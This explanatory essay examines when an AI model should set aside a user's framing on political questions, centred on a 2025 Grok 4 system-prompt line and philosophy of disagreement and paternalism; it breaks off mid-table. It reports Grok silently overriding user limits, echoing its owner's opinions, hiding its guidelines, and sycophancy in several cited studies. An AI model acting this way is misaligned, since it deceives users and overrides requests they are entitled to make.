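# When an AI Model Should Set Aside a User's Framing on Contested Political Questions

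## The instruction, the parties and the kinds of framing

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before a user's messages to an AI model, usually where the user cannot see it. On 13 July 2025, the system prompt of Grok 4, a chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, included a line about political questions. If a query was "a subjective political question forcing a certain format or partisan response", Grok was allowed to ignore "those user-imposed restrictions" and pursue "a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Someone who asked for a one-word verdict on a war might therefore get several paragraphs, and someone who asked for the case for one party might get Grok's own view instead.

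Users often put limits on the answers they want, and some of those limits are poorly suited to a contested question, meaning one on which informed people disagree about the facts, the values or both. Every company that lets a model talk about politics faces the question of whether the model should keep to those limits anyway.

The operator is the company or developer that deploys a model and writes its system prompt (OpenAI calls it the "developer"). The user is the person who talks to the model. The user's framing is anything in a request that limits or tilts the answer. A model overrides the framing when it answers without keeping to it, whether or not it tells the user.

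### What the wording permits

xAI did not define "subjective", though the whole permission hangs on it. "Who should one support in this war?" is surely subjective and "Did inflation fall last year?" is surely not, but a great deal of politics lies between them. "Yes or no, does immigration raise crime?" has statistics behind it, and also a choice about which crimes and which immigrants to count. There is something odd in the wording, too. The permission covers subjective questions, where one would least expect to find a true answer, and it sends Grok off to seek the truth there. Perhaps xAI meant the facts that surround a value judgment, or perhaps it meant that some value questions have better and worse answers. The sentence fits either reading.

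The word "forcing" limits which requests the instruction covers. "In two sentences, please" specifies a format, but it forces very little unless two sentences rule out an honest answer. "Forcing" also applies to "partisan response", so the instruction covers a journalist who demands that Grok pick a side. On a natural reading, it also covers a student who needs the affirmative case for a school debate, even though the student knows the case is one-sided and wants it that way.

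The word "may" gives Grok permission, whereas xAI used firmer language elsewhere in the same prompt, such as "Do not mention these guidelines and instructions". Grok can therefore reply with either one word or an essay and still be within the rules. Users cannot predict which they will get, and nobody can tell from a single transcript whether the model departed from its instructions.

The line lets Grok ignore "user-imposed" restrictions. It does not free the model from restrictions that xAI imposes, so any independence it grants is only from the user.

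The phrase "non-partisan viewpoint" is the hardest to interpret. It could mean a fair account of what each side believes, or a conclusion that Grok reaches without regard to party, which might happen to match one party's platform. The word "viewpoint" suggests a conclusion. So does a nearby instruction that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that have empirical support, which is not how one would ask for a neutral survey. But xAI's text does not settle the point, and the two readings lead to very different answers.

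### When xAI added the line, and what became of it

The line is not in the copy of the Grok 4 prompt that programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2025) saved on 11 July 2025, but it is in the copy of 13 July. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, dates two xAI prompt updates to 13 and 15 July, so the line was probably added in the earlier one.

The line on user framing came with other edits. The 11 July version had Grok assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and the 13 July version extended this to users of X, Musk's social network. Politically incorrect claims now needed "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". According to Fortune (2025), xAI had changed the prompt on 7 July to encourage politically incorrect answers, and Grok's answers then appeared to tilt to the right. The 13 July edits therefore look like a partial retreat, but this is an inference.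 In the statement that Willison (2025) quoted, xAI explained that Grok had searched the web for its surname and found an offensive meme, and that it had searched for Musk's opinions, but gave no reason for the line on user framing.

xAI has a public repository of its prompts on the code-hosting site GitHub, under the name grok-prompts. Willison traced another July addition, about Grok's identity, to a file there called grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2. In the 13 July copy the identity instruction comes directly after the line on framing, which makes it likely that the same file held both. Even xAI's own copies were imperfect evidence of what users were talking to: Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, complained that the company updated the repository by hand and that the published text did not always match the deployed one.

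What happened next is less clear. A copy of the Grok 4 prompt dated 21 July lacks the line and uses the wording of 11 July. That would fit The Decoder's account of 15 July, in which xAI brought back an earlier prompt. But the copy also lacks a sentence on independent analysis that xAI had just announced, so it may be an older text with a later date.

The copies from later models are more consistent. The line is absent from a Grok 4.1 beta prompt of December 2025 and from a Grok 4.2 prompt of February 2026. Under the February prompt, Grok is instead to present the relevant perspectives on questions of value "without expressing partiality", and it is not to "blatantly endorse" parties or political groups. *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), a leaked text from April 2026, also lacks the line, but this is weak evidence because most of the text describes tools.

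Outsiders have also lost their best means of checking. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed xAI as regularly releasing its full prompts, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. By the following April, Willison (2026) described Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat products. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's repository, showed in May 2026 that the last change was six months old. xAI probably dropped the line at some point after July 2025, but it is unclear whether the newest Grok models have anything like it.

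### How instructions reach a model

Three things shape what a deployed model does with a political question, and they differ in who controls them and how fast they change.

Training comes first. The developer adjusts the model's internal parameters, using a vast quantity of text and then examples and ratings of good answers, until the model has settled habits, such as how long its answers run, how readily it voices an opinion and what it refuses to do. Changing these habits takes time and money. The system prompt comes next, followed by the user's message. The model processes the system prompt afresh in every conversation, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. Discussing the 7 July change, Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that a new prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on ideological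 bias in language models, describes the system prompt as a practical, low-effort way for a provider to steer a model's politics, and cites the controversy over Grok as an example.

On grok.com, xAI is both developer and operator, but elsewhere these can be different companies. The Decoder describes an "Unprompted Grok" for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. A business that builds a product on it becomes the operator and can write its own rules. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's published prompts also do not apply to customers who use Claude through its API. An instruction like xAI's therefore applies to one product, and the same model may behave differently in another.

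When these sources of instruction conflict, the operator's instructions normally override the user's, and the firm rules that the developer trained into the model override both. xAI ranked the operator above the user in its December 2025 prompt: "System messages take precedence over user messages." OpenAI similarly ranks instructions by levels of authority. If the operator has given no instruction on a point, the model usually follows the user's wishes, and if the user has given none either, it uses its default.

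The ranking holds only "normally" because it is a trained tendency that models do not always follow. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, gave an example on 11 July, before the prompt contained the line. Willison asked Grok 4 about the conflict between Israel and Palestine, in a question that began "Who do you support" and ended "One word answer only." The reply was "Israel", while another user who asked the same question got "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you" to "who should one", Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and produced a long answer with a comparison table, although xAI's prompt gave it no permission to do so. A few runs cannot show why the wording mattered, and chance may have played a part, since these models can answer the same prompt differently each time. But Grok could already set a user's limit aside without the line, so removing the line from a prompt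 would not guarantee that it stopped.

### Five kinds of framing

"User-imposed restrictions" covers several things that call for different treatment.

- A format limit fixes the length or shape of an answer. "What are the 3 biggest problems in the world?" is a mild one, from the questions that *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) put to ChatGPT. Three items leave room for almost any opinion.
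- A forced choice allows only listed options or a single pick, and forbids hedging. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from a company that makes software for testing models, has a clear case: the model must agree or disagree with a statement in one sentence and must not "hedge, equivocate, or claim neutrality".
- An assigned side asks for advocacy, as in "Write a speech in favour of a wealth tax."
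- A built-in premise is a claim that the question takes for granted, so that a direct answer appears to accept it. "Why has the minimum wage destroyed so many small businesses?" is an example.
- A declared identity tells the model who is asking, as in "I'm a conservative; what should I think of this bill?"

These kinds of framing overlap. "One word answer only" looks like a format limit, but it forces a choice when the question is about whom to support. In the run that ended in "Palestine", Grok's displayed reasoning listed "Israel", "Palestine" or "Neither" as the answers the user probably expected. Some framings are also unobjectionable. "How does climate change affect the world?", another question from *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, has a true premise, and a model that challenged it would be unhelpful.

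A declared identity doesn't have to appear in the question. For the same study, researchers saved the political views of two invented people in ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one chat to the next, then asked their eight deliberately neutral questions in separate chats. If the answers lean towards the stored views, the framing has influenced them without appearing in the chat, perhaps long after the user forgot mentioning those views.

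xAI's line covers fewer of these framings than it first appears to. It clearly covers forced choices and assigned sides, and it covers format limits when they are tight enough to constrain the answer. A built-in premise introduces a claim without the reader noticing, but it does not force anything, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. A declared identity gives the model a reason to tilt its answer but does not restrict it. Users are least likely to notice these last two framings, and a company worried about its model's independence might have started with them.

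### Ways of departing from a framing

A model that does not keep to the user's framing has three options. It can refuse to give a substantive answer. It can answer differently and say so, for example, "One word would mislead here, so this is a short summary." Or it can answer differently without telling the user.

How much the silence matters depends on the framing. A user who asked for one word and received a table can see that the model ignored the limit. Willison does not report whether Grok gave an explanation. A user who assigns the model a side may well miss the change. Someone who asks for the strongest case for a wealth tax and gets a lukewarm one that leaves out the best arguments without saying so may conclude that the case is weak. An unannounced change is even harder to spot when the answer would have reflected the user's declared identity, because the user never sees that version.

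xAI's July 2025 prompt did not require Grok to tell users about an override, and the instruction not to mention its guidelines discouraged it from giving the real reason. It could still have said that it was dropping the one-word limit. Whether it did so was left to the model.

Some answers keep the user's framing and add to it. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reprints a lightly adapted version of Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. The prompt has the model argue the side the user assigned, except for very extreme positions, and then close with opposing views or disputes about the evidence. The user did not ask for this addition but can plainly see it.

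### Three positions

There are three main positions on what a model should do when a user's framing of a contested political question gets in the way of the answer it would otherwise give.

One view is that the model should set the framing aside and reach its own conclusion from evidence and argument, which xAI permitted in July 2025. Another is that it should answer as asked, because the request belongs to the user, who may have good reasons for wanting a particular word or only one side. A third is that it should describe the dispute fairly and leave the judgment to the user.

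Companies mix these in practice. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt, the model can take an assigned side, but it should also be "cautious about sharing personal opinions" where political debate is ongoing. A later Claude prompt, which Willison quoted in 2026, applies the no-verdict rule to the dispute over the US export controls that had made Anthropic suspend access to two of its own models that June. Claude was to give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions", as on any other current political topic.

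## The case for setting the user's framing aside

### Formats that leave no accurate answer

The case for setting aside a user's framing starts with formats that leave a model no way to answer accurately. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two meteorologists who study the same data and know the same forecasting models. One becomes 55% confident that it will rain tomorrow and the other 45%, so they almost agree. Suppose a listener allows each of them only one word, "rain" or "dry". The listener will hear one of each and conclude that the experts flatly contradict each other.

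When a user forces a yes-or-no answer to a political question, they cannot tell whether the model's "yes" reflects 55% confidence or 99%. When the question involves values, the best answer may not be among the options. For example, someone asked to choose between Israel and Palestine might want to support one side's claim to land and the other's claim to security, and neither option expresses that view.

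This argument justifies less than xAI permitted. A one-word limit often still allows an honest answer, such as "disputed" or "neither", so the argument applies fully only when the user has also ruled out those answers, as Promptfoo's test does. Even then, it supports only the smallest departure that removes the error, which is usually a sentence, not five searches and a comparison table. Many users also know that a one-word verdict is crude and want it anyway, so a model that overrules them could be accused of epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people form their beliefs for their own good.

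### Questions with a premise inside

A user who asks a loaded question may not know that anything is wrong with it. Philosophers call a premise built into a sentence a presupposition. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, and "Why has the minimum wage destroyed so many small businesses?" presupposes that it has destroyed many.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained how such claims gain acceptance. He compared a conversation to a baseball game. Both have a score at every stage that determines which moves are acceptable, and in a conversation the score includes whatever the parties are taking for granted. A batter who walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, has made a mistake. In a conversation, however, the score tends to adjust so that the move becomes correct. If someone says something that needs a missing presupposition,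 the presupposition comes into existence, "provided that nobody objects". Lewis called this the rule of accommodation.

Suppose a model answers the minimum-wage question with three reasons why small businesses closed. Because it didn't object, it has helped to establish that the minimum wage destroyed them, though nobody has argued for that claim. The user's next question can build on it, perhaps by asking which party would repeal the law.

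The remedy is to object to what the speaker presupposes, as when someone breaks in with "Wait a minute". The philosopher Rae Langton named this "blocking" in "Blocking as Counter-Speech" (2018). In its standard form, as Caponetto and Cepollaro (2023) describe it in *The Philosophy of Counter Language*, the hearer states the hidden claim and then denies it. The speaker may still win the argument, but now has to argue for the claim openly.

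A plain "no" does not challenge the assumption behind a remark. In Caponetto and Cepollaro's example, a man sees a woman in a large car and remarks that she will no doubt have her husband park it. "I don't think so" disputes the prediction but leaves in place the assumption that women are worse drivers. Yes-or-no questions about politics can raise the same problem. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models whether voters resented the fact that the AfD, a German far-right party, did not favour permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD does favour them, so answering either "yes" or "no" accepts a false premise. A user who adds "one word only" rules out every accurate reply except one that objects to the question. The case for setting the framing aside is strongest here, because a model that complied would mislead the user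 about a matter of fact.

Models have not always objected when they should. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a companion experiment with 1,104 German prompts that falsely placed a politician at a rival party's conference, either giving a speech or performing a magic show. The researchers chose premises that a person would reject at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected them in 84% of its answers, while the small open model Mistral-7B rejected them in 2% and accepted them in 92%. Both models date from 2024 or before, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that a model can go along with a falsehood when the only pressure from the user is the wording of the question.

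Most political premises are hard to judge. Economists disagree about how much minimum wages harm small firms, for example, and a model that flatly denied the harm would be as careless as one that took it for granted. The model should say that the premise is disputed and then answer the part of the question it can.

Blocking also has drawbacks. Caponetto and Cepollaro report the worry that spelling out a prejudice to deny it makes it easier to recall, and Fraser, in *How to talk back*, discusses the same problem for negative replies to misinformation. Timing matters too, because some changes to a conversation are easier to make than to undo. *Can 'More Speech' Counter Ignorant Speech?* extends this point from hateful speech to ordinary falsehoods about policy. If that is right, a model should object before it answers, because a caveat in the last paragraph comes after the model has treated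 the premise as true for several paragraphs.

Caponetto and Cepollaro describe a quieter method, "bending", in which the hearer replies as if the speaker had meant something harmless. A model bends the minimum-wage question if it silently answers "How does the minimum wage affect small businesses?" instead. The information may be excellent, but the model has overridden the user's framing without notice, and the user may never realise that the original question had a fault. Caponetto and Cepollaro see a use for bending when open contradiction would be dangerous, for instance when the speaker is the hearer's boss. A model faces little such danger from its user and could tell the user that it is answering a different question.

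None of this counts against a request that openly assigns a side. Lewis allowed that people may take a claim for granted merely "for the sake of the argument", and when a student asks a model for the affirmative case in a debate, it is clear that the premise is assumed only for the exercise.

### Answers that travel without their prompts

People who see the answer later would not know that the user limited it to one word. Grok's answers, "Israel" and "Palestine", could each circulate as an image captioned "Grok picks a side", and readers might take the word for a considered position. They also would not know how many attempts it took. Because answers vary between runs, someone who wants a particular word can keep asking until it appears and post only that run.

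If a user forces a one-word answer, that word can be quoted in a headline without the reasons readers could have used to judge it. Those readers also cannot object to a bad premise, because they were not in the conversation.

Still, the risk that an answer will be shared out of context is a weaker reason to set aside the user's framing than a false premise is. The harm depends on what other people do with the answer, while overriding the framing inconveniences every user who wanted one word for private reasons. A model also can't prevent cropping, because a user can post the most quotable half-sentence of a careful paragraph. It can put the qualification in the same sentence as the verdict, so that removing it takes some effort. An assigned speech is less likely than a bare "yes" to be mistaken for the model's opinion, because a page of rousing rhetoric for a wealth tax is recognizable as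 a speech.

### What a framed answer is worth

Even the person who wrote the prompt may learn less from the answer than they think. An answer is evidence about a question only if it would probably have been different had the truth been different, and a framing can lead the model to give the same answer whatever the truth is.

Suppose a user has no idea whether a certain policy reduced crime and puts the chance at 50%. The model is right 80% of the time on such questions. If the policy worked, the model says "yes" with probability 0.8, and if it did not, the model wrongly says "yes" with probability 0.2. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes the chance that the policy worked and the model says "yes", and divides it by the total chance of hearing "yes":

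(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

So "yes" moves the user from 50% to 80%. Now let the framing alone fix the answer, so that the model says "yes" whether or not the policy worked. Both probabilities become 1:

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5 / 1 = 50%.

The user has learned nothing. In the intermediate case, the framing fixes the answer half the time and the model reports its best judgment the other half. If the policy worked, the chance of "yes" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it did not, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Then:

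(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%.

| How often the framing fixes the answer as "yes" | Chance of "yes" if the policy worked | Chance of "yes" if it did not | Where "yes" should leave the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| A quarter of the time | 85% | 40% | 68% |
| Half the time | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 50% |

When the framing decides half the answers, the user's gain from a "yes" shrinks by two-thirds, from 30 points to 10. But the framing never produces a "no" here, so a "no" can only come from the model's judgment and should take the user down to 20%, just as it would without any framing.

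Other researchers use the same structure. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) models sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers towards the user's views, by treating each response as either an honest report of what the model's own information indicates or, with a fixed probability, a repetition of the user's stated view. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) offers a possible reason for sycophancy. Users tend to check answers that surprise them and accept the ones they expect. A less reliable model does worse when checked because its answers tend to be further from the truth, so its best strategy is to stay close to what the user already believes.

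The damage comes when users don't discount the answer. A user who thinks the model is reporting its best judgment will go to 80% when the answer supports only 60%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models such a user, who reasons flawlessly except for believing that the chatbot is impartial. Repetition makes the error worse. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the AI chooses examples that fit the user's hypothesis and the user counts each one as fresh evidence, so the user grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. With the numbers above, someone who hears "yes" three times and treats each answer as independent would reach about 98%, when they should still be at 50% if the framing determined all three answers.

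People who see a reposted answer do not know which way the prompt pushed it. If framing determined half of such answers, and pushed towards "yes" and "no" equally often, a "yes" should make these readers 65% confident that the answer is correct. The true figure is probably lower, since people choose which answers to post.

The calculation is the same whoever fixed the answer. If the operator's system prompt makes the model say "yes" half the time regardless of the facts, the user should again be only 60% confident in a "yes", and only 50% confident if the prompt always does so. The user is worse off in this case, because people can see their own framing and allow for it but usually cannot see the operator's. Replacing the user's slant with a hidden one from the operator makes the answer no more informative and the error harder to notice.

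The argument has two limits. First, "right 80% of the time" assumes that there is a right answer, which is doubtful for some questions of value. Second, the arithmetic is a reason to distrust a verdict that the user chose in advance, but it mostly doesn't apply when the user wants arguments instead. A speech in favour of a wealth tax is no evidence that the tax is a good idea, because the user chose the conclusion, but it can teach the user the arguments for it. If a capable model's best case is weak, that is also informative.

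### When the user insists

Suppose the model answers and the user replies, "No, you're wrong. Just say yes." Philosophers have written a lot about how to respond to disagreement, but most of it concerns "epistemic peers", people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

Christensen argues for moving a long way towards a peer's opinion when the two of you disagree. In his example, two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each has been right in about half of their past disagreements. Christensen thinks they should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the same "equal weight view" with an argument about a horse race. You think Horse A won, and a friend who judges races as well as you do thinks Horse B won. If you were entitled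 to be 70% sure of your own verdict, you would be entitled to the same confidence in every later dispute. After enough disputes, you could conclude that you were the better judge, with no evidence except that the two of you had disagreed. Elga calls that absurd. It would be equally absurd for a model to treat every disagreement with a user as evidence that the user is unreliable.

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that this leaves out the evidence the two people started with. If a mathematician finds a valid proof and a colleague wrongly rejects it, the mathematician should become somewhat less certain, because anyone can make mistakes. But the proof is still powerful evidence, and one person's failure to see its force does not cancel it. On Kelly's "Total Evidence View", what one should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that others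 read it differently.

These philosophers all give weight to an opinion because it is a sign of the truth, and for a model under pressure this agreement matters more than their differences. Kelly compares a weather forecaster, whose predictions of rain come true 80% of the time, with litmus paper that turns red in acid. Both count as evidence because they reliably go with the thing they indicate. A user's insistence usually doesn't. A demand like "One word only" is not evidence about the subject. "You're wrong" does express an opinion, and the model should give it whatever weight the user's reliability warrants, but repeating it adds very little. If a user would repeat it 90% of the time when right and also 90% of the time when wrong, the repetition should not change the model's view at all. Kelly's mathematician consults several colleagues separately and takes care that they do not influence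 one another, which provides better evidence than hearing from one colleague four times.

A user's refusal to back down is still some evidence for their claim if they normally back down when unsure, and Elga includes each person's confidence among the circumstances one should consider. A nurse who persists in a claim about hospital routine may well know something the model does not. And if the user brings a new argument or document, the model should weigh it like any other.

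Researchers can test whether a model responds to the evidence in an opinion or to the person who holds it. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, asks a model how probable an outcome is in three ways: with no opinion attached, with an unnamed person predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The difference between the first two answers shows how far an opinion moves the model when it isn't the user's. Any further shift when the prediction is the user's suggests sycophancy, since an opinion is not normally stronger evidence when the user holds it.

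The same literature gives less support to the model's own verdicts. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann does not count Beth as a peer on abortion, because she thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. This is how Elga avoids the conclusion that everyone should give up their political convictions. But a model that reasoned like Ann could dismiss anyone whose politics differed from the slant of its training, and those are the people best placed to correct it. On Kelly's view, by contrast, peers' opinions come to outweigh the original evidence as more of them weigh in independently, and if a vast number of peers split evenly, everyone should suspend judgment. People take many of their political opinions from parties, families and friends, so those opinions are far from independent, and a split counts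 for less than its size suggests. Even so, while a model has good reason to hold out against one insistent user, it has much less reason to be confident on a question that has long divided informed people.

### Whether a model has conclusions of its own

A critic might say that all this assumes a neutral framing that does not exist. The developer chose the training text and decided which answers to reward, so a model that sets aside the user's framing is left with the developer's.

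But the case for override needs only a modest meaning of "own". A conclusion is the model's own if the model reaches it across a range of neutral wordings, keeps to it when the user's wishes change, and revises it when the evidence changes. This does not require the model to have beliefs or an inner life. Kelly points out that litmus paper does not believe that a liquid is acid, yet its colour is still evidence. Kelly also imagines a forecasting machine that enters a certain state, after which it rains the next day 70% of the time. The state only has to track the rain to count as evidence. It also matters little that somebody else shaped the model, since people get their habits of judgment from parents and teachers and we still think they have views of their own.

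A model that says "yes" whenever the user hints at "yes" does not meet the definition, because it follows the user's wishes. Neither does a model that praises the same party whatever the party does. It may be steady under pressure, but it ignores evidence. A conclusion that Grok reached by searching for Elon Musk's opinions would change if Musk changed his mind, so it is hard to call it Grok's own. In other cases, the model may have no conclusion to find. If it gives opposite answers in different runs under a one-word limit, removing the limit does not uncover a settled view, and the accurate report would be that the model's answers vary.

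This reply does not fully answer the objection. Training can bias a model's answers in the same direction however a question is worded, and the bias may be slight enough that the model still responds to evidence, but too weakly. Such a model would meet the definition. Its conclusions would be independent of the user pressing it but not of its developer, and an operator that advertises independence from users should not imply independence from the developer. How far to trust the conclusions depends on the model's record, which outsiders can check on facts about crime or inflation but hardly on verdicts about abortion.

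### Moral verdicts and understanding

Even a reliable moral verdict might do little good for the person who receives it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009) that there is something wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding, a set of abilities that includes explaining in her own words why it is wrong and working out what follows in similar cases. Without it, she can't justify herself to other people, and when she does the right thing, she doesn't do it for the reasons that make it right.

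A model that sets aside the user's framing to deliver its own moral verdict puts the user in Eleanor's position. It may do this to many people at once, giving them all the same opinion.

But the objection counts at least as heavily against doing what the user asked. "One word answer only" is a request for pure moral testimony, a verdict without reasons. A model that breaks the limit to explain what is at stake gives the user something to understand. Hills's argument therefore supports the part of xAI's line about ignoring the restriction, but counts against supplying a "viewpoint" in place of the answer the user wanted, because someone can adopt a viewpoint without thinking.

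Hills's worry is also limited to moral claims, and much of a political question is not moral. Nobody loses anything by trusting a good source on last year's inflation rate. Someone may also have good reason to defer on a moral matter, for example if they know that anger at an ex-spouse is distorting their view of custody law. And a verdict given with reasons can serve as advice that the user examines and may reject. Arguing with a definite opinion may even teach people more than reading a balanced list.

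That depends on whether they read the reasons, and a person who asked for one word may be the least likely to do so.

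## The case for answering as the user asked

### Requests that are tasks

The case for overriding a user's framing rests mostly on the assumption that the user wants to know what is true. Many people who put limits on a political answer want something else. A student has to argue for a wealth tax at a debating club. A campaign worker needs a first draft of a speech. A voter wants to see how one party defends its housing policy before turning to the other party's. A researcher has to sort 2,000 survey replies using software that accepts only "support", "oppose" or "unclear" for each. None of these people has revealed their own beliefs or asked about the model's.

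If the model overrides these requests, it fails at the job. The student gets a balanced essay and has nothing to read out, and the researcher's software stops when a reply opens with a paragraph on nuance. People often do this sort of work for each other, and they don't consider a defence lawyer dishonest for leaving out the prosecution's case.

Adults can decide which question to ask, even when they want information. A user who asks "What is the best argument against rent control?" is not asking whether rent control is a good idea, so a balanced assessment of the policy would be a poor answer. The user may already know the arguments for rent control, or may have just read a long article in favour of it, in which case a one-sided answer would make their overall picture more balanced. The model usually knows very little about what the user has read or already knows.

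A user may also have a reason to force a choice, such as testing the model. Willison asked Grok for a one-word answer about Israel and Palestine to see how it would behave, not to decide whom to support. Promptfoo bans hedging so that it can compare models, which is hard to do if they all reply that the matter is complicated. Forced answers may be a poor measure of a model's politics, but a tester who asks for them has made a clear request.

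### Interfering with people for the good of their beliefs

Paternalism means overruling people for their own good. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991) named one variety, in which some people control what others get to hear. For example, an American judge may keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors would probably make too much of them. Goldman thought such control was sometimes justified, even though it leaves people with less evidence.

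Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's book *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013) gives a more exact definition. A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, does so without consulting them, and is meant to make them epistemically better off, for instance by giving them more true beliefs or fewer false ones. Whether setting aside a user's framing meets these conditions depends on the details.

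When Grok sends five paragraphs to someone who wanted one word, the interference is mild. The user can skip to the end or try another model, and Goldman treated the availability of other channels as a reason to let someone control one of them. The interference is greater if the user asks for the case for a wealth tax and gets a weakened one, because the model withholds arguments the user asked for. The campaign worker with a speech to write may not be inquiring into anything, so overriding that request is bad work rather than epistemic paternalism.

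A model that changes the question without asking has not consulted the user, even if it announces the change. When it writes "One word would mislead here, so this is a short summary," it is reporting a decision it has already made. Asking first would take an extra turn, so it is often better to give the one-word answer the user asked for and add a sentence of context, which leaves little interference to object to.

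The condition about purpose is difficult to check because xAI gave no reason for its line. If xAI wanted users to be better informed, the condition is met. If it wanted to prevent screenshots captioned "Grok picks a side", it was protecting itself or other readers, and the override was not paternalistic in Ahlstrom-Vij's sense. But Seana Shiffrin, in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000), argued for a broader definition, on which the wrong is to replace someone's judgment with one's own, on a matter within their control, because one thinks one's own judgment is better. That definition covers any override justified on the ground that the model knows better than the user what the user should ask.

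An act can meet the definition and still be right. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people are too confident in their own judgment to volunteer for the corrections they need, so somebody else sometimes has to impose them. But whoever interferes must have evidence that the interference will very probably make some people epistemically better off and nobody worse off, and moral and practical reasons must not count against it.

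Correcting a false premise can pass this test. Telling a user that the AfD does favour permanent border controls leaves nobody with worse beliefs. xAI's line, as written, fails because it also covers requests to argue an assigned side, and a debate student who gets a hedged case learns less about the arguments than one who gets a strong case. "Nobody worse off" is a demanding standard. A defender of the line could ask for a weaker one, under which large gains for many users outweigh small losses for a few. The defender would then have to estimate both the gains and the losses, and a model can rarely tell from one message which kind of user it is answering.

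Emma Bullock's "Knowing and Not-Knowing For Your Own Good" (2018) poses a dilemma for epistemic paternalism, the practice of interfering with people to improve their beliefs. If better beliefs are valuable because they make a person's life go better, epistemic paternalism is only ordinary paternalism, and the improvement must be weighed against everything else the person cares about. If better beliefs are valuable for their own sake, it is hard to see why a small gain in accuracy would justify interfering with anyone. Either way, the fact that an answer would be more accurate is not enough to justify setting aside the user's framing.

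The judge in Goldman's example also has some advantages over a model. The rules of evidence are public and bind both sides, and a higher court can review the ruling.

### Mill and the one-sided case

Chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is probably the best-known defence of free discussion, and people often cite it in favour of hearing both sides. Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. He thought that suppressing even a wholly false opinion does harm, because "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Without a serious challenge, people will hold the accepted view as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means.

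Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments from believers "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them", not just from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. A balanced summary that answers each argument with "however" or "critics argue" is the teachers' version. A student who asks for only the strongest case for a wealth tax is asking for something much closer to what Mill recommended.

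Mill argued that where an important truth has no real opponents, we should invent them and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". A capable model can play this part for any position at any time, even though it doesn't believe what it argues, provided it makes the strongest case it can.

Mill also gives some support to the other side. He admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more partisan, and that it mostly benefits calmer bystanders. There is hope when people have to listen to both sides, he wrote, but "it is when they attend only to one that errors harden into prejudices". His defense of one-sided advocacy therefore assumes that people also hear the opposition's advocacy, and someone who only ever asks for speeches in praise of their own party does not. The model could still write such a user a strong speech and offer an equally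 strong reply.

Mill's argument may also apply only partly to models, because his targets were governments and public opinion that silence people. A model that declines to write a speech silences nobody, since the user can still write it. One reply is that a model with hundreds of millions of users could affect public debate by turning down wealth-tax speeches, even though a single speechwriter who did so would not. In its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) warned against avoiding topics "in a way that, if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints".

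### The levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is the most detailed attempt to turn deference into rules. It sets a target that OpenAI concedes its released models do not fully meet. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can displace them | Example |
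|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Spec only | Nothing in a conversation | No sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or its own messages | OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | The operator, plus some defaults | Root and system rules; the operator can also change the defaults | "Give hints, not solutions" in a maths tutor |
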